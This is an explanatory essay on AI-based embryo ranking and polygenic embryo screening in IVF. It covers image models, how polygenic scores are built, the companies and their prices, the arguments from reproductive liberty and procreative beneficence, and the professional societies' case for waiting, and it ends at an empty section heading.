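# AI-ranked embryo selection and polygenic screening: what the rankings predict, whom they affect and what they should optimise

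## How embryos are ranked, and by what

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which a clinic combines eggs and sperm outside the body, grows the embryos for about a week and places one, occasionally more, in a womb. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and about 2 in 100 American babies are now conceived through IVF, according to Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*. One round of treatment often yields several usable embryos, so someone has to decide which to transfer first. For most of IVF's history, an embryologist made that choice by examining the embryos under a microscope.

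An embryo ranking is a software-generated ordering of one couple's IVF embryos that suggests which to transfer first. In image-based ranking, a machine-learning model analyses photographs or time-lapse video of the embryos and predicts which is most likely to lead to a pregnancy. In polygenic embryo screening (PGT-P), a company analyses the embryos' DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each, which is a weighted sum of many DNA variants that estimates a person's genetic tendency towards a disease or trait. The image model's prediction can be checked within weeks of the transfer, but a polygenic score for Alzheimer's disease may not be testable until the person is about seventy, near the end of the century.

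### From egg to transfer

An IVF cycle begins with about ten days of hormone injections, which make the ovaries ripen several eggs instead of the usual one. A doctor draws the eggs out with a needle, and the laboratory adds sperm the same day or injects a single sperm into each mature egg. The next morning, an embryologist looks for two pronuclei, the packets of DNA from the egg and the sperm. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, a review by Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), gives two pronuclei as the standard sign of normal fertilisation. Over the following days, the embryologist checks how many cells each embryo has and how evenly it divides. By day five or six, surviving embryos have become blastocysts, hollow balls of a hundred or more cells. The inner cell mass will form the fetus, and the outer layer, the trophectoderm, will form the placenta. Embryologists grade both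 parts and the blastocyst's expansion on a scale such as the Gardner system.

Couples who want genetic testing need a biopsy at this point. The embryologist removes a few cells from the trophectoderm (five or six, according to the testing company Orchid) and sends them to a genetics laboratory. The clinic freezes the embryo because Orchid takes one to two weeks to return results, far longer than a blastocyst can be kept in a dish. Once the results are in, the clinic thaws the chosen embryo and transfers it. The University of Michigan's fee sheet, *Genetic Testing of Embryos* (2024), lists a separate $2,496 charge for the biopsy, and the genetics laboratory sends its own bill.

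Each step of IVF reduces the number of embryos available. If a doctor collects twelve eggs from a thirty-six-year-old woman, the round rates that clinics typically give patients suggest that about ten will be mature and about seven will fertilise normally. Roughly half of those will reach the blastocyst stage, leaving three or four to biopsy, and perhaps two of these will have the right number of chromosomes. Freezing and thawing destroy few embryos, but transferring a chromosomally normal one leads to a birth only a little more than half the time. Results vary widely between cycles and worsen steeply with age. Many cycles in women in their early forties end with no embryo to transfer.

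A ranking can only order the three or four embryos that remain, but advertised benefits tend to assume more. For instance, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the New York company projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ between the best and the worst of ten embryos.

### Ranking by picture

Experienced embryologists grading the same embryos by eye can rank them differently. Time-lapse incubators, which photograph each embryo every few minutes, partly addressed this problem. The first generation of software took measurements from the film, such as the hour at which an embryo reached five cells, and fed them into a formula, but people still had to decide which measurements mattered.

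Newer systems drop that step. They use convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to pick out visual patterns by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Training uses an archive of films of past embryos whose outcomes the clinic knows. Each film has a label, say 1 if a fetal heartbeat followed the transfer and 0 if none did. The network produces a number between 0 and 1 for a film, and the training procedure compares that number with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats many times across the whole archive. The clinic then runs the trained network on films of a new patient's embryos and ranks the embryos by the result.

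The best-documented commercial example is iDAScore, from the IVF equipment maker Vitrolife. Vitrolife's *Fully automated analysis* describes training iDAScore on more than 180,000 time-lapse sequences and ranking embryos by the likelihood of a fetal heartbeat. It also advertises an assessment time of about 21 seconds, compared with about 208 for an embryologist working by hand. Clinics now have trial evidence on whether iDAScore's choices are better than an embryologist's.

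A network learns to predict the label it is trained on, and products use different labels. Maresca and colleagues describe one network that separated high-quality from low-quality embryos with 97 per cent accuracy and another that separated viable from non-viable ones with 64 per cent. The higher accuracy does not show that the first is the better tool for getting pregnant, because "quality" there refers to how an embryo looks.

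Most published accuracy figures describe how well a model separates embryos across a whole population of patients. As Maresca and colleagues point out, however, the clinic needs to know which embryo in a single batch to transfer first. A model could do respectably on the population-wide test by picking up signs of the mother's age, but this would not help to rank one woman's embryos, because the mother's age is the same for all of them.

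### Ranking by DNA

People's genomes differ at millions of known places, called variants. At most of these, a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of the less common version, depending on what each parent passed on. In a genome-wide association study, researchers use DNA and medical records they already hold from a large number of people to estimate, one variant at a time, how much a trait changes on average with each extra copy. This estimate is the variant's weight. Nearly all the weights are tiny, and a weight may reflect a neighbouring variant, or the circumstances of the families that carry the variant, instead of any biological effect of its own.

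The polygenic score adds the pieces up:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j x_j$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is the number of copies of variant *j* that the embryo has (0, 1 or 2), *β*<sub>j</sub> is the weight from the study, and *m* is the number of variants. An invented example with three variants and three sibling embryos shows the whole procedure.

| | Copies of variant 1 (weight 0.10) | Copies of variant 2 (weight −0.05) | Copies of variant 3 (weight 0.20) | Score |
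|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Embryo B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Embryo C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

For embryo A, the sum is 2 × 0.10 + 1 × (−0.05) + 0 × 0.20 = 0.15. If the trait is a disease, the lowest score comes first and the ranking is C, A, B; if it is height and the parents want a tall child, the ranking reverses to B, A, C. The siblings differ because each parent passes on one of two copies at random. At any position where both parents carry two identical copies, all their embryos are the same.

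Actual scores use thousands of variants. Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021), in *From Genotype to Phenotype*, a paper from a group with ties to the testing company Genomic Prediction, set out one way of building them. They fit all the weights together, by finding the set of weights that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\vec{y} - X\vec{\beta}|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

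The first term measures how far the predictions *Xβ* fall from the trait values *y* of the people in the training data. The second penalises every nonzero weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving only variants that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. For height, about 22,000 variants remained, and the correlation between predicted and actual height was 0.64. For educational attainment, about 17,000 remained, and the correlation was 0.27. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that each score accounts for, about 41 per cent for height and 7 per cent for education. Both figures come from people in the general population, and a score may be less accurate at distinguishing between siblings.

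Companies and newspapers call this AI. The description is fair in that the weights come from machine learning on large datasets, but the score, at least in the form Raben and colleagues describe, is a long sum. They reported that neural networks had shown no consistent advantage over it, and that the amount of data limited progress. Most of the data come from people of European descent, and the scores work best for them.

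A parent can't interpret a raw score of 0.15, so the company compares it with the scores of a reference population and combines the result with how common the disease is to produce a statement such as "9 per cent lifetime risk". Risk changes steeply with score at the extremes. Raben and colleagues found that people in the top 1 per cent of scores for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm, were about ten times more likely to have it. Risk varied only modestly near the middle of the range, and most embryos' scores are closer to the middle than to the extremes.

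A genome is hard to read from a handful of cells. Laboratories copy the DNA many times before sequencing it, and the copying introduces gaps and errors. Herasight, a company with a laboratory in North Carolina, has developed a method called ImputePGTA that avoids some of these problems. It combines the sparse data from an ordinary chromosome test with full genome sequences from both parents. Barring new mutations, every stretch of an embryo's DNA is a copy of a stretch from one parent, so a few readings can be enough to identify which stretch it is, and the parent's sequence fills in the rest. Parents can therefore obtain polygenic scores without a clinic that works with a specialised laboratory.

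### The older tests on the same cells

Genetic testing of embryos long predates polygenic scores. *Foretelling the Future* (Smolarczyk, Szeliga and colleagues, 2025) describes three established tests that use the same biopsy as polygenic screening. PGT-A counts chromosomes, because an embryo with one too many or too few will usually fail to implant or miscarry. PGT-M looks for a single-gene disease that the parents are known to carry, such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease. PGT-SR is for parents whose chromosomes have swapped segments, which can leave an embryo with missing or duplicated material. PGT-A is the most common of the three and typically costs around $5,000 a cycle in the United States, according to FertilityIQ's *Costs of PGT-A*.

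These tests sort embryos into those with the fault and those without it, apart from some ambiguous results. PGT-P has no such dividing line, so parents can rank embryos but can't pass or fail them. Smolarczyk and colleagues report that several professional societies object to PGT-P for this reason: single-gene testing sets aside only embryos that are affected or at very high risk, while with polygenic scores every embryo in the batch will be above average for something.

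In practice the distinction blurs because one report may include all of these results. Orchid's *Patient Information* lists chromosome counts, single-gene tests and polygenic scores from one biopsy. A couple may read on the same page that embryo 3 has an extra chromosome 21, which is nearly certain, and that embryo 2 has a somewhat lower risk of diabetes than embryo 1, which is an estimate with considerable uncertainty.

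### Who sells what

Genomic Prediction, a New Jersey company that also trades as LifeView, was the first to offer polygenic embryo screening. In 2019 its scientists reported the first clinical use of a polygenic score on embryos, for type 1 diabetes. WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo* profiled the first child born after polygenic screening, a girl named Aurea. Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus followed. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, from May 2026, compares what these three firms report. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* and The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* add details on Nucleus and Orchid. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives the clearest account of Genomic Prediction's place in the market.

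| Seller | What the software reads | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | DNA from the biopsy | Disease risks and an overall health measure (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Orchid | Whole genome from the biopsy | Chromosomes, more than 1,200 single-gene conditions, polygenic disease risks (The Washington Post) |
| Herasight | Chromosome-test data plus the parents' genomes | Disease risks, height, body mass index, longevity, IQ (NPR) |
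| Nucleus | DNA data for up to 20 embryos | About 2,000 hereditary diseases, height, body mass index, IQ, eye and hair colour (CBS News); also baldness, acne and left-handedness (NPR) |
| Vitrolife | Time-lapse video | Likelihood of a fetal heartbeat (Vitrolife) |

The division between health and other traits is less firm than the table suggests. Genomic Prediction tests only for health, but Astral Codex Ten describes a partnership through which the company's customers could send their raw data to Nucleus for predictions of IQ and height. Any firm with a set of weights can score the raw data once a couple has it.

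Nucleus charges about $6,000 for a batch of up to 20 embryos, Komando reports, while Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, or $10,000 for four. Herasight is the most expensive, and its price is the least clear. GeneSmith's *The practical guide to superbabies* (2026) mentions a standard product at $50,000 and a cheaper one without the IQ score, which a reader's comment puts at $20,000. A radio feature on the company from late November is titled *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026). Vitrolife sells to clinics, not to parents. These prices do not include IVF, which costs tens of thousands of dollars a cycle in the United States, according to Live Science (2026).

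Polygenic screening is currently a very small part of IVF. The number of people who use it is uncertain, and the only figures come from the companies that sell it. NPR reported that by May 2026 these companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, with dozens and possibly hundreds of births. Genomic Prediction said it was already working with 150 clinics in 2020, though some of them may have ordered only chromosome counts.

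### Objective, proxy and alignment

In artificial intelligence research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want when they can give it only something they know how to measure. Embryo ranking has the same structure. Software maximises a number, and a person acts on the result, which helps determine who is born.

The objective of a ranking is the quantity it is built to maximise. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. A ranking is aligned if its objective matches what the people whose interests count have good reason to want. Much of the dispute over embryo ranking is about whose interests count, which this definition leaves open.

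Image models are trained to predict a fetal heartbeat some weeks after transfer. This is a fairly close proxy for the healthy child the couple want, because most pregnancies that reach a heartbeat end in a birth. Maresca and colleagues nonetheless argue for judging the models by time to live birth, because couples who go through several failed transfers often give up treatment before the one that would have worked.

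Polygenic rankings involve more steps. The weights in each score are chosen to minimise error in predicting a trait among adults in a database, many of them born in the middle of the last century. The trait may be a proxy, as years of schooling are for intelligence. Somebody then has to combine a dozen or more scores into one ranking. *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (Metacelsus, 2026), written from the perspective of a prospective parent, explains that Herasight and Genomic Prediction often average the predicted disease risks, weighting each by how bad the disease is. One measure of badness is the disability-adjusted life year, which adds the years of life lost to a disease to the years lived with it, with the latter scaled by severity. Heart disease gets a large weight on this measure because it kills so many people today. But a boy born in 2027 with a high risk would be unlikely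 to fall ill before middle age, around 2072, and Metacelsus argues that the disease weights should allow for forty-five years of medical progress. If they don't, the ranking could put the wrong embryo first even if it predicted heart disease perfectly.

A commenter on GeneSmith's guide suggests that parents can start without weights by discarding any embryo that a sibling beats on every trait they care about, since no set of priorities could favour it. The logic is sound, but it rarely rules out many embryos. If ten traits vary independently, the chance that a given embryo loses to another on all ten is 1 in 1,024, though risks for related diseases tend to run together, which raises the chance somewhat. For nearly every pair, then, someone must decide how to weigh diabetes risk against schizophrenia risk. If that decision is built into the company's default score, many parents may never notice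 that there was a choice.

A bad choice of weights will take a long time to correct from experience. A clinic learns within weeks whether a transfer produced a heartbeat, and Vitrolife can retrain its model on the result. But nobody will know for half a century whether children selected for low Alzheimer's risk develop the disease less often, and nobody will ever know how the embryos left in the freezer would have fared.

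## The case for letting parents use the rankings

Supporters of polygenic screening can accept most of this uncertainty. A couple with four frozen embryos who want one child must choose which to use first, and supporters argue that an uncertain estimate is a better basis for that choice than none. Two different arguments support letting parents use the estimates. The argument from liberty is that the decision belongs to the parents, so anyone who would keep relevant information from them has to justify doing so. The argument from procreative beneficence is that parents have reason to choose the embryo whose life they can expect to go best. People often conflate these arguments, but a parent could accept either one without the other.

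### Reproductive liberty

The liberty argument starts from ordinary medical ethics. *Subsidizing PGD* (2019), whose title uses an older name for genetic testing of embryos, divides autonomy into two parts. Sovereignty is a patient's control over her own body, which nobody may cut or inject without her valid consent. Self-determination is a person's right to decide the course of her own life. Because few things change a life as much as having a child, the paper extends self-determination to decisions about when, how and with what technology to have one. It credits the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin with first describing this right to "procreative autonomy".

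IVF patients already choose between embryos. In BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded the Avenues fertility clinic in London, points out that British consent forms for thawing routinely ask patients which embryo they would like transferred. Patients don't have to give a reason, so a woman may pick embryo 3 because she liked its photograph or because three is her lucky number. It is hard to see why those reasons should be acceptable but an estimate of diabetes risk should not. In BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, Hickman doubts that any judge would make a patient accept embryo 3 when she had asked for embryo 1.

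Parents can decide to transfer none of their embryos, though, so it isn't quite true that one must go first. *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* (Polyakov, Amor and colleagues, 2022) describes a couple from an early report who had five embryos tested, learned that all five had a raised risk of breast cancer, and transferred none. The couple were within their rights, but they had gone through IVF and ended up without a pregnancy because of a risk that millions of women live with.

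The liberty argument also covers only the parents' choice, not what a company says to influence it. Polyakov and colleagues accept that clinicians should disclose information that might affect a couple's decision, and that couples should be free to take or refuse a validated test. They object that sellers play up the benefits and play down the limits, which leads people to decisions they would not endorse if they knew more. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviews 54 articles on the ethics of screening, including several whose authors would leave the decision to fully informed parents. One group in the review expected most such parents to decline. That would not weaken the argument, which does not depend on how many parents choose screening.

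If parents may choose an embryo on any grounds they like, they may choose it for eye colour as well as for a lower risk of heart disease, so this argument supports Nucleus as much as Orchid. Anyone who wants to permit screening for disease but forbid it for height needs a further premise about what selection is for.

### Procreative beneficence

In a 2001 paper subtitled "Why We Should Select the Best Children", the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that, of the children they could have, parents should select the one expected to have the best life, or a life at least as good as the others', on the available information. He imagined a couple with two IVF embryos. Tests find nothing wrong with embryo A and a predisposition to asthma in embryo B, and the two are otherwise alike. The couple has a reason to reject B and no reason to prefer it, so he concluded that they should choose A. He extended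 the argument to genes that affect intelligence, since these may also affect how well a life goes, and would allow parents to select for them even if social inequality grew as a result.

Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, restated the principle more carefully. *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions?* quotes their wording, in which parents have "a significant moral reason" to select the child whose life is expected to go best, if they have already decided to have a child and selection is possible. The principle assumes that some lives contain more wellbeing than others, that information available now helps predict which lives these will be, and that a future child's wellbeing gives parents a reason to act. Critics dispute whether "best" can be measured on one scale, and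 whether choosing one embryo over another benefits anyone, since each would become a different person.

If the assumptions hold, parents have a stronger reason to prefer one embryo when the difference in expected wellbeing is larger. A difference of ten percentage points in the risk of a serious disease gives them a fair reason, while a tenth of a point gives them almost none. If the information shows no difference between the embryos, they may choose either.

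The principle of procreative beneficence is easiest to apply to embryo selection. *Non-invasive prenatal testing for 'non-medical' traits* (2021) compares embryo selection with a blood test during pregnancy. Parents who act on the blood test have to end one pregnancy and begin another, so the principle would apply mainly when they could have another child and the termination would be only a small burden. Parents with several frozen embryos have to pick one anyway. *Reclaiming 'abnormal' embryos after preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2026) describes a clinic that uses the principle to set priorities among several embryos. The clinic does not treat it as a veto when a patient has only embryos with abnormal or doubtful results, on the ground that nobody can have a duty to make a choice they don't have.

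Whether the principle amounts to a duty has been disputed from the start. Savulescu defined "should" as having good reason, but he also held that a parent with good reason to have the best child, and no reason against it, is morally required to do so. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objected that Savulescu conflated the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children, which most people would accept, with the claim that they must produce the best child possible, which far fewer would. Even excellent parents don't do everything that would be best for the children they already have. According to Teo (2025), in *From Abstinence to Assistance*, Savulescu now calls the principle a *pro tanto* duty, meaning a moral reason that stronger reasons can outweigh. This answers much of Sparrow's objection but makes the principle less striking,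 since a couple who skip the test because they can't afford it, or because it offends their religion, may be doing nothing wrong.

Savulescu and Kahane present procreative beneficence as superior to procreative autonomy, so they evidently see the two principles as rivals. But the principles conflict only over how parents should choose. A couple who toss a coin to decide between an embryo predisposed to asthma and one that isn't have the right to do so, though Savulescu would consider it a mistake.

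Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes the beneficence argument in dollars. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five embryos and advertised a 12-percentage-point fall in the risk of type 2 diabetes. At that price, the test pays for itself if avoiding the disease is worth about $27,000, and he thinks anyone who injects insulin would say that it is. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* objects that Genomic Prediction's calculator compares unrelated people, and that the benefit among siblings is smaller by a factor of about 1.4. That correction raises the break-even figure to roughly $38,000, which barely weakens his conclusion. The delay is a stronger objection, because Alexander concedes that the same money, invested until the child reached the usual age of diagnosis, might grow more than twentyfold. He also discloses that he has used Orchid and Herasight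 on his own embryos and may invest in the field.

### How companies and clinicians argue today

Companies argue mostly from parents' liberty. In CBS News' *Nucleus Genomics CEO explains how "genetic optimization" tools help parents select traits*, Kian Sadeghi, who runs Nucleus, defends "the parents' right to know". He says the service is not eugenic, because it gives people information and lets them decide how to use it. He considers it legitimate to want two or three extra inches of height, or a couple of IQ points. Schleede, speaking for a testing company in a report by Michigan Public (2026), describes customers who "don't want to simply roll the dice". Herasight argues more from benefit to the child, and its best example is a couple who both have type 2 diabetes. The company calculates that choosing among ten embryos would lower their child's lifetime risk from 50 per cent to between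 30 and 40, depending on ancestry. Few couples have ten embryos, but a family like this one has far more to gain than most.

Hickman makes a narrower case, that British law should allow polygenic screening for health only, with compulsory counselling and accountable providers. She opposes selection for intelligence or looks. Two of her patients had already used data-protection law to get their embryos' raw data from the laboratory that had counted the chromosomes, then sent it to an American company for scoring. Her clinic remained responsible for their treatment but could not help them interpret the results. She argues that a ban leaves couples who can afford this to do it without advice.

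Hickman also calls the legal line between single-gene and polygenic disease "technical, not ethical". British parents may screen for Huntington's disease or for the BRCA variants that raise the risk of breast cancer, so by her argument a father with type 1 diabetes should be able to screen for the condition he has lived with. This is hard to answer as a point about suffering, but weaker as a point about prediction, because a Huntington's test is close to certain and a polygenic score only indicates a higher or lower risk. That gap is smallest for families with a history of the disease. Cohn and colleagues quote company employees and shareholders who put the relative risk reduction for type 1 diabetes at 72 per cent in high-risk families. Hickman's argument is much weaker for a couple with no such history who face a dozen small differences in risk.

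Peter Thompson, chief executive of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's fertility regulator, replied in BioNews' *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that patients have no automatic right to the raw data, and that a clinician who acted on a preference based on polygenic results would be breaking the law. The regulator's scientific advisers also expect that couples would set aside embryos that would have been healthy at birth. A ranking need not have that effect, since the lowest-ranked embryo can stay frozen for a later attempt. But some parents will still treat a ranking as a verdict, as the couple who transferred none of their five embryos show, and this is a reason for the counselling Hickman proposes.

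Her limit to health needs its own defence, because neither liberty nor Savulescu's principle justifies it. Teo offers a version of procreative beneficence that comes closer, in which parents select the child expected to suffer least. That favours a lower risk of schizophrenia and gives little reason to select for height. But it may not exclude intelligence. *Non-invasive prenatal testing for 'non-medical' traits* lists depression, psychological distress and earlier death among the outcomes associated with lower cognitive ability. If those links are causal, a rule about suffering would also support using the IQ score.

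### Savulescu on a test that isn't ready

Savulescu also co-wrote, with Polyakov and six others, the 2022 paper whose subtitle calls polygenic selection "not ready for prime time". It concludes that nobody should offer the test outside research. The paper still quotes procreative beneficence with some sympathy and finds no fault with parents who want the best for their future child, so it is not clearly a retreat from his 2001 position.

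The two positions are compatible because the principle is that parents should act on relevant information, and the 2022 paper questions whether the scores provide much of it. Researchers derive the scores from people who grew up in conditions that today's embryos will not share, and it will take decades to confirm whether the predictions hold for those embryos. Someone can likewise think doctors should prescribe drugs that work and still object to prescribing a particular drug before its trial. For couples who undertake IVF only to select an embryo, the paper puts the added risks to the child at around 1 per cent, which could cancel a small gain from using the score.

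The verdict is somewhat harder to reconcile with the principle for couples who are having IVF and a biopsy anyway. Polyakov and colleagues accept that scoring those embryos adds no physical risk for the woman or the child. Even a score only slightly better than chance would give such a couple some reason to prefer one embryo, so the case for withholding it has to rest on other harms: misleading sales material, difficulty choosing when there are too many numbers, later regret, and the possibility that selecting against one disease raises the risk of another. These harms are real, but better counselling could reduce at least the first two. The verdict was also based on the evidence available in 2022, so Savulescu could change his mind about the test without changing the principle.

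### When an available test becomes an expected one

Parents who are formally free to refuse a test may still feel pressure to take it. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (2024) calls reproductive autonomy perhaps the most prominent argument for screening, but also reports the criticism that social pressure makes the promised choice "somewhat of a façade". Companies add to this pressure. CBS News reported that in December 2026 Nucleus was still advertising with the words "have your best baby", and a couple who decline screening may well wonder whether they are settling for less. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses firms such as Herasight of pushing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

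In fertility medicine, optional tests and procedures have quickly become part of normal treatment. A reply to Thompson in BioNews gives two British examples. The HFEA's advisers gave chromosome counting their worst rating in 2019, citing a lack of benefit and some evidence of harm. By 2023 they rated it green for reducing miscarriage in most patients, and most licensed clinics now offer it. Egg freezing rose from 2,567 cycles in 2019 to 6,932 in 2023. The reply uses these cases to argue that official caution can give way. They do not show that anyone felt pushed, and many of the women presumably wanted what they bought.

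Defenders of liberty can answer that nearly every useful test creates some expectation that people will use it, and that withdrawing it from everyone is an odd way to protect the freedom of those who would refuse. Clinics could instead leave polygenic scores out of the standard report unless patients ask for them, and regulators could restrain the advertising. This is a good answer for the liberty argument, but procreative beneficence has more trouble with the objection. On that view, parents have a moral reason to use a sound, affordable test, so relatives may feel entitled to criticise those who decline. Savulescu can reply that a moral reason doesn't justify compelling anyone, but he can't dismiss the relatives' disapproval as groundless.

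### The burden on women

Both parents may want the ranking, but only one undergoes the injections and the surgery. Alexander, though enthusiastic, describes a month or two of miserable procedures with a decent chance of having to repeat them. Polyakov and colleagues note that IVF carries potentially serious risks and that the biopsy may lower the chance of pregnancy.

Ranking can add to this burden even for women already in treatment, the group for whom Alexander confidently recommends it. The usual reply is that these women bear the burden anyway. But a ranking is more useful when there are more embryos to rank, and Nucleus sells a $30,000 package that covers up to 20, several times what one round usually yields. A couple who take seriously the figures used to sell the rankings have a reason for the woman to undergo another round of egg collection.

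The two arguments lead to different conclusions for a woman who could conceive without IVF. On the liberty view, she may accept the risks of treatment for her own reasons, as people do with cosmetic surgery, provided the decision is really hers. Because this view rests on her sovereignty over her own body, it also rules out a partner or mother-in-law deciding for her. Procreative beneficence gives her little reason to start IVF. The gain from choosing among a few embryos would have to outweigh the hormones, the surgery, the cost and the added risk to the child, which is doubtful at present. Public funding, which both Alexander and *Subsidizing PGD* favour, would cover the cost but not reduce the other burdens.

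## The case for waiting until the rankings are proven

Under the liberty argument, the burden of proof falls on anyone who would keep the rankings from parents, but the main professional societies place it on whoever offers the rankings. They hold that a clinic should know that a test helps patients before selling it, and nobody yet knows this about polygenic screening.

### What the societies recommend

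The most recent position comes from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), a body for fertility specialists with members in more than 100 countries. Its ethics and practice committees wrote a joint report, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), which ASRM (2025) announced on 8 December 2025. The committees say clinics should not offer polygenic screening for now. Researchers may use it, but only under an institutional review board, which approves and supervises studies on people. The committees accept that patients' choices deserve respect, but they don't think autonomy alone can justify widespread use of an unsettled technology.

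Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2024) had already reached the same conclusion in *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, written for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. They leave the social and ethical questions aside and argue only that the evidence is too thin. They also say that individual clinicians may refuse to arrange the test and should tell patients that it lacks clinical validation.

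The European Society of Human Genetics was the harshest critic. Writing on its behalf in *The use of polygenic risk scores in pre-implantation genetic testing*, Forzano, Antonova and colleagues (2021) called the practice "unproven" and "unethical". Better data alone would not satisfy them, because they want a public debate about which traits parents may select, and they want it held before anyone takes the technique further. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) endorsed their position in February 2022 in a short statement, listed among its *Position statements*. ESHRE rates the scores' usefulness for choosing embryos as "low to non-existent", though it allows that particular groups of patients might benefit one day.

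ESHRE gave four reasons. Every embryo in a small batch will have a raised score for something, so discarding the high scorers achieves little. Siblings' scores overlap heavily. The scores leave out environment and lifestyle. And selecting against one disease may raise the risk of another. Two of these reasons now look weaker, partly because of *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024), a review that ESHRE supported. De Wert had signed the geneticists' statement three years earlier. The review points out that the variance in scores among one couple's embryos can be as much as half the variance in the whole population. It also found that most pairs of diseases are either genetically unrelated or positively related, so selecting against one will more often lower the risk of the other than raise it.

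Capalbo and colleagues still concluded that clinics should offer screening only within research, mainly because they feared it would lead to unnecessary IVF and discarded embryos. They expected later guidelines to become "more nuanced", but ASRM's opinion, published a year and a half later, was no less strict.

### Three standards for a medical test

Geneticists judge a test by three standards, which Grebe and colleagues define. Analytic validity is how accurately the laboratory identifies the genetic feature it is looking for. Clinical validity is how accurately the test identifies the disease or, in this case, predicts it. Clinical utility is the balance of benefits and risks from using the test, above all whether acting on the result makes people healthier. A laboratory could read an embryo's DNA perfectly and correctly predict a slightly lower risk of diabetes, yet the test could still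 leave a couple worse off if it led them to pass over the only embryo that would have become a baby.

Analytic validity is the closest to being settled. Grebe and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared embryos' scores with the same children's scores after birth. The scores agreed closely, but Grebe and colleagues wanted other groups to repeat the result. A few months later, Capalbo and colleagues cited several demonstrations of very close agreement and listed errors in reading the biopsy among the problems with at most a minor effect. Most of those demonstrations came from companies that sell the test, so independent confirmation would still be useful.

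The evidence on clinical validity is mixed. The score for coronary artery disease is one of the most predictive available, yet Grebe and colleagues report that more than half of the people in the top tenth of scores are never diagnosed with it, while 16 per cent of those in the bottom tenth are. The score gives real information about risk but falls far short of predicting whether a particular child will develop the disease. Using such scores on embryos raises further doubts, because the scores come from data on older, mostly European adults, whose early development differed from that of an embryo that spends its first week in a laboratory dish.

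All four societies find that clinical utility has not been shown. Grebe and colleagues found no published reports of short-term or long-term outcomes that could be used to assess it. They also question what researchers should measure. Company projections usually count how many people ever get a disease, but parents presumably care about how much illness their child lives through. A man who develops heart disease at eighty instead of fifty-five counts as one case either way, even though he has gained twenty-five years without the disease.

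### The harms of starting too early

Forzano and colleagues treat polygenic testing as a form of screening, and the usual rule for a screening programme is that its benefits must clearly outweigh its disadvantages. No benefit has yet been proven, so under this rule even fairly unlikely harms are important.

The most serious harm is the loss of usable embryos. If a couple's top-ranked embryo fails to implant, they could transfer the second, but ASRM worries that couples who feel uneasy about a "suboptimal" embryo will go through IVF again to get a better one. The woman then risks bleeding, infection and overstimulated ovaries a second time. The remaining embryos stay in the freezer or are thrown away, although Capalbo and colleagues note that even embryos with above-average risk scores are likely to grow into adults with none of the diseases on the report. Couples who work down the list avoid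 this loss, and infertile couples will probably do that because they came for a baby. Fertile couples who began IVF to get the ranking have less reason to settle for the second embryo, so the harm will probably fall mostly on them.

False reassurance is harder to measure. A child with a low polygenic score for breast cancer may still carry a rare single-gene variant that makes the disease likely, so Grebe and colleagues would want single-gene testing alongside any polygenic test. ASRM also fears that people who know their genetic risk is low will take less care of their health, though nobody has data on whether they do.

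Rankings could instead make parents anxious. Even the chosen embryo will almost always have a raised risk of something, so its parents may spend years watching a healthy child for symptoms. The only study of patients' reactions that Capalbo and colleagues found was a survey of eight customers by Genomic Prediction, which sells the screening. Six reported little or no regret and low anxiety, but such a small survey, run by the seller, can't settle the matter.

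ASRM raises a harm that would last for a family's whole life. If a couple transfer their embryos in order of rank, the second child comes from a lower-ranked embryo, and relatives may regard that child as less healthy. The rankings are hardly stable enough to justify that view. Capalbo and colleagues calculate that if the share of variation a score explains rose from 5 to 10 per cent, which could happen within a few years, the embryo originally ranked first out of five would keep its place only 54 per cent of the time. An updated score might well rank the second child's embryo above the first child's, and by then both children could already be born.

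Good counselling could prevent some of this, but Grebe and colleagues report that most IVF clinics do not employ certified genetic counsellors and rely on counsellors who work for the testing laboratory or a remote service. A laboratory's counsellor has a conflict of interest when a patient asks whether the test is worth buying.

### Where disease ends and traits begin

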